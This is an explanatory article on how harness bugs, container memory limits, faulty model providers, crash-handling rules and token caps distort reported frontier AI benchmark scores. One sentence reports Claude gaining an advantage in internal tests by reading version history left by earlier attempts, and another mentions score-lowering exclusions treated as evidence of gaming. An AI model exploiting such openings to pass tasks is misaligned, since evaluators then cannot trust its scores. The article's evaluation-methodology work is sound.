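# Harness bugs, infrastructure failures and scoring errors in reported frontier AI evaluations

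## How a frontier score is produced and where it can go wrong

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to decide whether the output passes. A benchmark is a fixed collection of these tests, called tasks, and a model's score is the share of tasks it passes. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are usually released with a set of these scores. Each score depends on both the model and the software that ran the test, and that software has bugs like any other.

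Developers publish scores in system cards, the documents that report a model's test results at release. Independent evaluators also run their own tests. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Benchmark maintainers often keep leaderboards too. One model can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark, and those scores sometimes differ.

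Frontier scores affect more than rankings. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company uses these results in its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks from its models), and flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case. For a safety decision, the worrying mistake is often a score that is too low, because the model then appears to lack a capability it has. To address this, METR (2024) advises evaluators that discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score, and it treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

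### A test with few moving parts

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The *harness*, the software that runs an evaluation, puts each question and its four options into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. The *grader*, meaning whatever decides pass or fail, searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key. The model isn't given a computer to work on, so limited memory or a slow disk can't lower its score. In experiments for Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one open model scored between 74% and 80% under different prompts and sampling settings. With so few questions, that difference was not statistically significant.

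Even a simple evaluation has parts that can change the score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites an older case in which LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's. The two programs used different prompt templates and extracted the answers differently. The harness also has to reach the model through a company's servers. When Epoch AI changed only the company that served several open models, their GPQA-Diamond scores changed. Some providers refused requests for exceeding a rate limit, and others returned empty or cut-off replies. The experiment counted errors that remained after retries as wrong answers. Epoch AI clears such errors before reporting a score on its public results page, except in pathological cases.

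### One agentic task from start to score

In an agentic test, a model has to carry out a task rather than just answer a question. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, includes building a Linux kernel from source. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a suite of tests, and a reference solution showing one valid approach.

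Scoring errors can start with the task instructions. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an audit of Terminal-Bench found that an agent can write a good script and still fail if the task doesn't say where to save it and the tests look in one particular place.

Next the harness starts the *environment*, which consists of the container, files, network and services the agent works in. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set the two to the same value in its cluster, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. An *infrastructure error* is a run that ends because of the testing machinery, such as when the container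 is killed or a call to the model fails.

The *scaffold* is the part of the harness that turns the model into an agent. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the loop and the handling of long contexts. *MetaPI* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents, describes a simple setup for Terminal-Bench whose only tool is a command shell. The model writes a command, the container runs it, and the output goes back to the model, repeating until the agent stops. Even in this setup, someone has to decide what to do with a malformed command, when to retry and what to cut when the record grows too long.

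Each command in the *MetaPI* setup has a 120-second limit, so a kernel build that takes longer in a single command times out, however competent the agent is. Evaluators also commonly set a time limit for the whole attempt and a *token budget*, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write in one attempt.

The harness grades the task after the agent has finished. It copies the tests into the container only then, so that the agent can't read them. The task scores 1 if the test suite passes and 0 otherwise. *MetaPI* counts a test run that times out or returns no verdict as an evaluation error rather than a failure, but many harnesses don't make this distinction.

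For a benchmark of N tasks, the score of run *j* is *r_j* = (tasks solved in run *j*) / N, and with several runs the usual score is the mean of the *r_j*. METR launches six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and converts the results into a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) at which it predicts that the model succeeds half the time. The runs should in theory take about a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious successes. METR publishes once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate.

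### The accounting identity

Two kinds of wrong result can enter this process. A *spurious failure* is a run that the harness scores as a failure for a reason other than the model's inability to do the task. An *unearned pass* is a run that it scores as a success although the agent did not do the task as intended. With one run per task, this gives an identity:

reported score = (tasks truly solved − spurious failures + unearned passes) / tasks counted

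"Truly solved" tasks are those the model would solve, in the chosen setup, if all the machinery worked. In an invented example, a benchmark has 500 tasks and the model truly solves 400 of them.

| What happens (invented figures, cumulative) | Passes recorded | Tasks counted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machinery works | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| Crashes end 24 runs that would have succeeded | 376 | 500 | 75.2% |
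| The grader passes 15 tasks that the agent did not do as intended | 391 | 500 | 78.2% |
| The evaluator leaves 23 failed tasks out of the count | 391 | 477 | 82.0% |

The final figure is 2 points too high, even though the crashes took away more passes than the grader gave. Nobody would suspect an error from the score alone, because the standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is about 1.8 points. Much of the error comes from leaving the 23 missing tasks out of the denominator, which raises the score only because all 23 were failures. Leaving out a random 23 would keep the score near 78.2%. Reduced denominators also occur in real evaluations. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble.

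All 24 crashed runs in the table would otherwise have succeeded, but real crashes usually also hit runs that would have failed. When Anthropic raised the memory ceiling from one to three times the benchmark's specification, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within noise, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Adding the whole infrastructure error rate back to a score would therefore overcorrect it.

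Readers usually can't fill in the identity for a published score. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. Some repositories count these runs in the score as if they were results, and more drop them without showing how many. Changing only the reporting rule on saved outputs moved scores by up to 20.9 points.

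### Which way an error pushes, and whom it hits

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set up partly to eliminate common bugs in agent evaluation, recorded spurious failures on TAU-bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. On the tasks that use the database, HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a scaffold built for the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader. TAU-bench grades a conversation only once it formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often signed off in a way that didn't count as an ending. Only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, against 98% for the specialised scaffold, and the harness recorded the ungraded ones as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose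 agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed. The HAL maintainers confirmed the problem and marked the affected rows as a lower bound in October 2026, but left the numbers unchanged.

Most of the gain from those recovered passes, though, came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can also achieve by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had found that the same benchmark also passes agents that should fail. An agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

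Simple harness faults can also produce unearned passes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go stale, reports that a mismatch between two components of its own harness caused every failed script to be recorded as a success. An agent can also find an opening itself. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

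For a ranking, whether an error affects every model or only some matters more than whether it raises or lowers scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that an update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds by removing a single setting for o3 and o4-mini. They fixed the problem, but an evaluator who missed it would have underrated those two models. Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at serving newer models than established ones, and new models are the ones people most want scores for. In some tasks in METR's suite, the instructions were to reach a stated threshold, but the grading required agents to exceed it. Anthropic points out that this penalised models that followed the instructions.

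Errors that affect every model can also distort comparisons. Suppose a fault makes a random tenth of the tasks impossible. A model that would have scored 80% drops to 72%, and one that would have scored 30% drops to 27%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 50 points to 45 because the stronger model would have solved more of the broken tasks.

### Error, choice of setup and chance

A score can also change without anyone making a mistake. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which adding one search helper reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on another coding benchmark. An evaluator may reasonably choose a standard scaffold to compare models, or the best available one to see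 how far a model can go, but should describe the setup to readers. One way to tell an error from a choice is to ask whether the evaluator, on learning what caused the change, would fix it or defend it.

Raising a memory limit can remove infrastructure errors at first and then gradually change what an evaluation tests. Anthropic found that extra memory, up to about three times the specified amount, mostly prevented accidental crashes. Beyond that point, agents began to solve new tasks by installing large software packages or running heavy test suites, and with no cap the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limit. A crash caused by a momentary spike in memory use is an error, but a firm limit that rewards economical programs is a legitimate test, though a different one from an uncapped run.

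Published corrections often combine bug fixes with changes to the test setup. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and later scored 95%. Anthropic attributes the 53-point increase to both bug fixes and a less constrained scaffold, but how much each contributed is unknown.

Chance is the remaining source of variation in scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness.

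Repeated runs reduce random error but do little about systematic error. A grader that rejects a correct answer will reject it in every run, and the close agreement between runs will make the score look reliable. Some infrastructure faults do behave like random error. For example, Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though it has not measured the effect. It advises distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

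## Separating machine failures from model failures

An infrastructure error and a wrong answer usually look the same in a final score. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to find out what ended each run and estimate how it would have gone on working infrastructure. Memory limits are the clearest example because Anthropic changed them deliberately and measured the effect.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

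Evaluators often run their containers on Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods* calls a container's guaranteed memory its *request* and its maximum memory its *limit*.

Suppose a benchmark specifies 2 GB of memory for a task. The agent's work uses 1.5 GB, except for a few seconds of compiling, when it uses 2.3 GB. The container keeps running through this spike if its memory request is 2 GB and its limit is 6 GB, but if both are set to 2 GB, the spike can kill the container even when the agent was about to solve the task.

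The two settings can easily end up equal by accident. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, if someone sets only a limit and nothing else supplies a default request, Kubernetes copies the limit into the request. The same documentation says the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces memory limits only when it detects memory pressure, so a container can exceed its limit for a while and keep running. The same spike in memory use might therefore end one run but not another, which makes the fault harder to recognise.

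### Anthropic's memory experiment

Anthropic noticed the problem while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and its container error rate was surprisingly high. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, whereas the leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

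Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting, but the success rate followed a different pattern.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3x the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
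| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, infrastructure errors clearly fell (p < 0.001), but there was no clear change in the score. According to Anthropic, in most of the crashed runs the agent explored until it hit the memory limit and was never on the way to a correct solution. Memory crashes affect runs that use a lot of memory, so the crashed runs are not a random sample.

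Anthropic says its data showed that most of the runs that stopped crashing with the extra memory would have failed anyway. The arithmetic fits this only loosely. About 3.7% of runs stopped crashing and the score rose by about 2 points, so at face value roughly half of those runs went on to pass, though a difference that small could be noise. The p-value of 0.40 means that the experiment couldn't detect an effect of the extra memory on the score, not that there was none.

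Above 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer hit an infrastructure error had passed, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from runs that previously finished and failed.

This happens in `bn-fit-modify`, one of Anthropic's examples, where the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models first install the standard Python data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to start with the second approach, and a generous limit removes that advantage.

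Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied, and it hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. It also varied the available memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but at five times the baseline they were only 1.54 points higher than at the baseline. Anthropic had expected a smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench, because fixing a bug in an existing program usually takes less memory than Terminal-Bench's tasks.

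Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both a guaranteed amount of resources and a kill limit for each task. An evaluator can choose the limit by running the benchmark at several settings and picking one where infrastructure errors have fallen but the score is still within noise of the strict setting. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that limit was three times the guaranteed amount. However, the noise depends on the number of runs, so an evaluator with only a few runs could justify almost any limit. Anthropic appears to have adopted the 3x limit for its own releases. According to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests of Claude Mythos Preview guaranteed the specified resources and set the ceiling at three times that amount.

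Anthropic also bases its advice to doubt leaderboard gaps under 3 points on this experiment. Sampling error accounts for 1 to 2 points, and moderate differences in resources added just under 2 more. The threshold is a rule of thumb from one benchmark. It's probably too strict for SWE-bench, where memory mattered less, and it's too lenient for comparing a tightly limited run with an uncapped one, where the gap reached 6 points.

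### What Terminal-Bench 4.0 did with the method

In the notes to version 2.1, the benchmark's maintainers reported that their own specifications for eight of the 89 tasks didn't provide enough resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Even an evaluator who followed those specifications exactly would have recorded spurious failures. The largest improvement after the revision was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The revision also repaired tasks with outdated software or misleading instructions, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of resources alone. The revision barely changed the ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958.

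In version 4.0, from August 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated time, processing power and memory for the whole benchmark. They credit Anthropic's experiment for the method but used a different reference point. Anthropic had looked for a limit that gave about the same score as strict enforcement, while the maintainers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the final results. Version 4.0 therefore comes closer to measuring what an agent can do when resources aren't a constraint. Every task also got the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach.

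In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, explains the reason for the change. Some tasks in version 3.0 failed because the budget was too small for the work, and reviewers could see this only by examining agents' behavior across the whole set. Bauer also ran the reference solutions and graders in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run would have missed. Other evaluators can do the same before they test any model, since a model can't be the cause when a known correct solution fails under load.

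The maintainers also removed eight of the 74 tasks and fixed 19. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy to distinguish between models, two had public solutions, two triggered refusals, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

The remaining errors are mostly refusals and replies that exceed the maximum output length, and neither is purely a machine failure. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The maintainers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs. Sonnet 5 is still listed at 12.4% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Some of its failures may be due to that setting being off, but nobody has measured how many.

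The scores for the two versions show why a change like this requires new runs. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0, and Claude Fable 5 at 34.1% and 44.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 34.6% to 37.3%, so an evaluator couldn't have corrected the old scores by adding a constant. Resources and tasks changed together, so these figures can't show what caused the uneven gains. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* requires affected tasks to be run again when the agent's environment changes, but allows maintainers to regrade saved work when only the grader changes. Snorkel AI has since announced version 4.1, which keeps the 66 tasks and fixes some of the graders.

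### METR's change of harness

While Anthropic changed one setting within a single harness, METR replaced its whole harness for its January 2026 update, moving from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Because METR revised its tasks at the same time, it also ran five models in both harnesses on the old tasks to isolate the effect of the harness.

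| Model | 50% time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | In Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Some of these changes look large, but the uncertainty around each estimate is much larger. For Claude Opus 4.5 in Vivaria, the 95% confidence interval runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference between the harnesses, though, because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both harnesses ran the same tasks. METR points out that the intervals therefore overstate how much two sets of runs should differ by chance.

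A paired test avoids this problem. It takes the difference between the model's scores in the two harnesses on each task, which cancels out the task's difficulty, and checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. It considers this reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them slightly better.

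METR also ran the test on each task, comparing the five models' scores in the two harnesses. A task broken in only one harness should show a large difference. Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but only three of these 82 differences were significant, about as many as chance alone could produce. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic pattern. It thinks the better results of GPT-4o and o3 probably explain why more tasks had higher scores in Vivaria.

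Finally, METR ran three of the models in both harnesses on the revised tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119, so the gap for o3 had disappeared. METR concluded that the new harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in its published horizons, and that most came from the revised tasks and random variation between runs.

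That conclusion is reasonable for METR's overall trend, where the changes partly cancel out, but it's less reassuring for a comparison between two models. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's in Inspect. METR reports no significant difference between harnesses for Sonnet 4.5, but the second comparison's three models didn't include it, so its rise from 122 to 164 minutes hasn't been checked further.

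### Open-weight models on faulty servers

In both of these experiments the evaluator controlled the machinery. Evaluators of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, often depend on another company for an important part of that machinery. Many companies host these models and sell access, and a mistake in one company's setup can look like a weakness of the model.

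The same model can score very differently depending on which provider serves it. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The model scored around 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own interface, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. Epoch AI recorded empty or cut-off replies from both low-scoring providers, so much of the gap probably comes from questions the model never got to answer properly. The figures are averages over four runs per provider and include errors that Epoch AI would normally clear before publishing a score.

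Even naming the provider isn't enough to identify the setup. Epoch AI got rate-limit errors and empty replies from Fireworks when it used Fireworks through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Other providers cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised.

Missing and truncated replies are easy to find in the records, but a wrong setting can leave every reply looking normal. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning effort, and Epoch AI found that the chosen level didn't reach Amazon Bedrock when the request went through OpenRouter. The model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who tested only the highest level would have seen a disappointing score but no error to investigate.

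An earlier comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, from August 2025, also led to a repair. The software developer Simon Willison lists its results for one open-weight model, which scored 93.3% through several providers, 80% through Microsoft Azure and 36.7% through CompactifAI. Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running an older version of vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and fixed the problem. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, so its score is weak evidence of how well the original model performs.

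Developers of open-weight models have started to check providers themselves. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, describes complaints about odd benchmark scores. Many came from users who had chosen the wrong sampling settings, so the company began enforcing the right ones on its own servers. It then found a large difference between its service and a third party's on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

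Moonshot AI now publishes a set of checks for providers. The first confirms that the provider applies the sampling settings correctly, and a provider must pass it before the benchmark tests begin. One benchmark test uses long mathematical answers, because some faults in memory handling and compression don't appear in short replies. Another checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in a valid format, since these errors accumulate over an agent's run. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in showing that its own service is more reliable than other providers', but Epoch AI's measurements also suggest that it is.

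Tool calls can fail even when the provider hasn't compressed anything or cut any replies short. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer trying to reproduce Kimi K2's tool-calling results on vLLM recommends using only copies of the model with updated chat templates. A chat template is a file that arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads, so an outdated one can cause a capable agent's tool calls to fail.

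Evaluators can't always solve this by using the developer's own service. METR needs a provider that won't retain any data, because its tasks are private, and Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often give weaker guarantees about data than third parties do. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* raises the possibility that degraded service from third-party providers inflates the measured gap between open and closed models, although it adds that METR and Epoch AI choose their providers carefully.

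As a precaution, evaluators can first run a public benchmark through the provider and compare the result with a score from a trusted source. Epoch AI describes this as a laborious process of trial and error. METR also tries each new model on a small development set and fixes spurious failures before starting the main runs.

### Rerunning, excluding or failing a crashed run

Even with careful preparation, some runs will still crash, and the evaluator needs a rule for handling them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* describes the options in Inspect. By default, the whole evaluation stops at the first error. The evaluator can instead tolerate a certain share of errors and leave those runs unscored. Other options are to retry a failed run a set number of times or to grade whatever the agent had produced before the error. Two groups that both used Inspect can therefore get different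 scores from the same crashes.

The bias of each rule depends on how the crashed runs would have ended. Let *c* be the share of runs that crashed, *p* the pass rate among the runs that finished, and *q* the pass rate that the crashed runs would have had on working machinery. Then:

true score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*

If the evaluator excludes the crashed runs, the reported score is *p*, which is too high by *c*(*p* − *q*). If the evaluator counts them as failures, the reported score is (1 − *c*)*p*, which is too low by *cq*. The table uses Anthropic's crash rate of 5.8% at strict enforcement and an invented pass rate of 60% among finished runs.

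| Pass rate the crashed runs would have had | True score | Score if they count as failures | Score if the evaluator excludes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 58.3% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

So neither rule is right in general. When a provider goes down for an hour, the outage probably affects good and bad runs alike, so *q* is close to *p* and excluding the affected runs does little harm. But if most runs that end in memory crashes were going to fail anyway, as Anthropic believes, counting them as failures gives the better estimate.

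Rerunning is the fairest choice after an outage, but it can inflate the score when the agent's own behaviour causes the crash. The UK AI Security Institute warns that inputs which often trigger an error also get more attempts, and so a better chance of success. Suppose that on a task like `bn-fit-modify` an agent chooses a high-memory approach half the time, which always crashes, and otherwise chooses a low-memory approach that succeeds 80% of the time. The agent scores 80% if the evaluator reruns each crash until a run finishes, but 40% if crashes count as failures.

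If the memory limit is a deliberate part of the test, 40% is the right score. If the limit is a mistake, neither number is right, because the approach that needed more memory could never finish. The evaluator then has to raise the limit and rerun all the attempts, including those that didn't crash. The Institute also advises checking whether the retried runs have significantly different results from the rest.

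Evaluations need a separate rule for refusals. By default, Inspect doesn't treat a refusal as an error and scores whatever the agent has produced. That makes sense when testing what users will get from a model, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, counting refusals as failures could make the model look less capable than it is.

In April 2025, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort. The model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Most of the missing runs had timed out or never produced a response, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reports that the harness was partly responsible, because it used only ordinary requests that wait for a complete reply, and these consistently timed out at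 higher reasoning settings.

Excluding the missing tasks would have given o3 a score of 82%, and counting them as failures would have given it about 30%. ARC Prize had evidence that 82% was too high. Answers that came back early were correct more often than later ones, and weaker settings were less likely to solve the missing tasks than the others. ARC Prize published the partial figures with a warning and kept them off the leaderboard.

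At medium effort, o3 was missing results for only seven tasks, so ARC Prize counted them as wrong and published a score of 53%, with a note about the missing results. Excluding those tasks would have given 57%, and the score would have been 60% if o3 had solved all seven.

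## Checking whether a token, step or time cap decided the result

A run can end early without any malfunction because the agent has reached a cap. Evaluators limit the tokens, steps, time or money an agent may use on a task, mostly to control costs and keep results comparable. ARC Prize planned to limit agents to five times the human number of attempts on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games, to save money, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

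When an agent reaches a cap, the harness stops it and grades whatever the agent has left in the container or, if the task requires a submission, records a failure. An agent that was one command away from a solution can get the same zero as one that could never have solved the task. The score therefore measures how often the agent succeeds within the cap, which may understate what it can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) states the token budget with its results, which many published scores omit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

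### Plotting score against budget

One set of runs is usually enough to check whether a cap mattered, provided the harness logged how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The evaluator picks a smaller budget, counts the runs that had succeeded by then, treats all the others as failures, and repeats this for a range of budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write the resulting curve as:

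*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s_i* · **1**(*κ_i* ≤ *t*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s_i* is the final score of run *i* (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and *κ_i* is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The last term is 1 if the run reached its final score within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise.

In this invented example, two agents each make 100 runs with a cap of 8 million tokens.

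| Successes within | 1M tokens | 2M | 4M | 8M (the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 38 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Agents A and B both score 50% at the token cap. Agent A's score had leveled off by then, so more tokens would probably do little for it. Agent B's score rose 10 points each time its token budget doubled, so its 50% is only a lower bound on what it could score with more tokens.

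McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the cap as (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀2, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Agent A's slope is 0 and agent B's is about 33. They call growth weak if the slope is below 1. This is a strict standard because it allows a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. Two late successes are enough to exceed that limit in their Terminal-Bench runs (86 tasks, five attempts each), and one is enough in their FrontierMath set, which has only 12 advanced mathematics problems. The number of late successes is therefore worth reporting next to the slope.

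Scores rarely level off completely as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that all of them kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gain from each further increase eventually shrank. It is therefore useful to estimate how much a realistic increase in the budget would raise the score.

A token curve can also be flat because something other than the token cap ended the runs. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once a separate model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Nearly all runs on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ended this way, so a higher token cap couldn't have changed them. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, when the agent got no feedback on its answers, 34.5% of runs reached the token cap. A step limit or a timeout can also flatten the curve, so an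 evaluator should count how many runs each limit ended.

McFadyen and colleagues also used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate how much performance evaluations miss at the usual budgets. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to their larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
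| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

Some of these gains come from extra guesses rather than longer work. The agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a task counted as solved if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the harness showed the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. The gain would probably be smaller in an evaluation that accepts only one answer.

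The gains for the two coding benchmarks are small only for evaluators who already use a generous budget. Usual budgets start below 1 million tokens, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

### METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR plotted this kind of curve in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using the 50% time horizon instead of the score. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used, and at each point on the curve it counted unfinished runs as failures. The model generally used the tokens productively, but the effect was modest beyond 5 million. METR concluded that the models in the plot were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. The cap therefore probably had little effect on the 2-hour-42-minute horizon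 METR published for this model.

For some models, the curve rises again just before the budget runs out. METR explains that the scaffold reminds a model to submit its solution when its tokens are nearly gone, so the rise isn't necessarily a sign that the cap is too low. Presumably some agents already had a working solution and were still checking or polishing it. Their runs counted as failures until they submitted.

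With a smaller cap, the reminder would have come earlier, and so would the bump. The curve therefore understates what these models would have scored under a smaller cap. A slope that includes the bump also exaggerates what they would gain from a larger cap, which an evaluator can avoid by measuring the slope just before the reminder.

A flat curve also applies only to the scaffold tested. METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and with a simple scaffold that automatically condenses older context. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, although METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks.

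### Why token counts don't carry over

METR chose 32 million tokens partly because the version of OpenAI's interface it used had no setting for requesting several alternative replies at once, so its scaffold consumed more tokens for each action. For example, if a scaffold needs three candidate replies of 1,000 tokens each and the history is 50,000 tokens long, a single request for all three uses 53,000 tokens, while three separate requests use 153,000 because each one includes the history. METR warns that such differences in interfaces and scaffolds can make direct comparisons of token use misleading.

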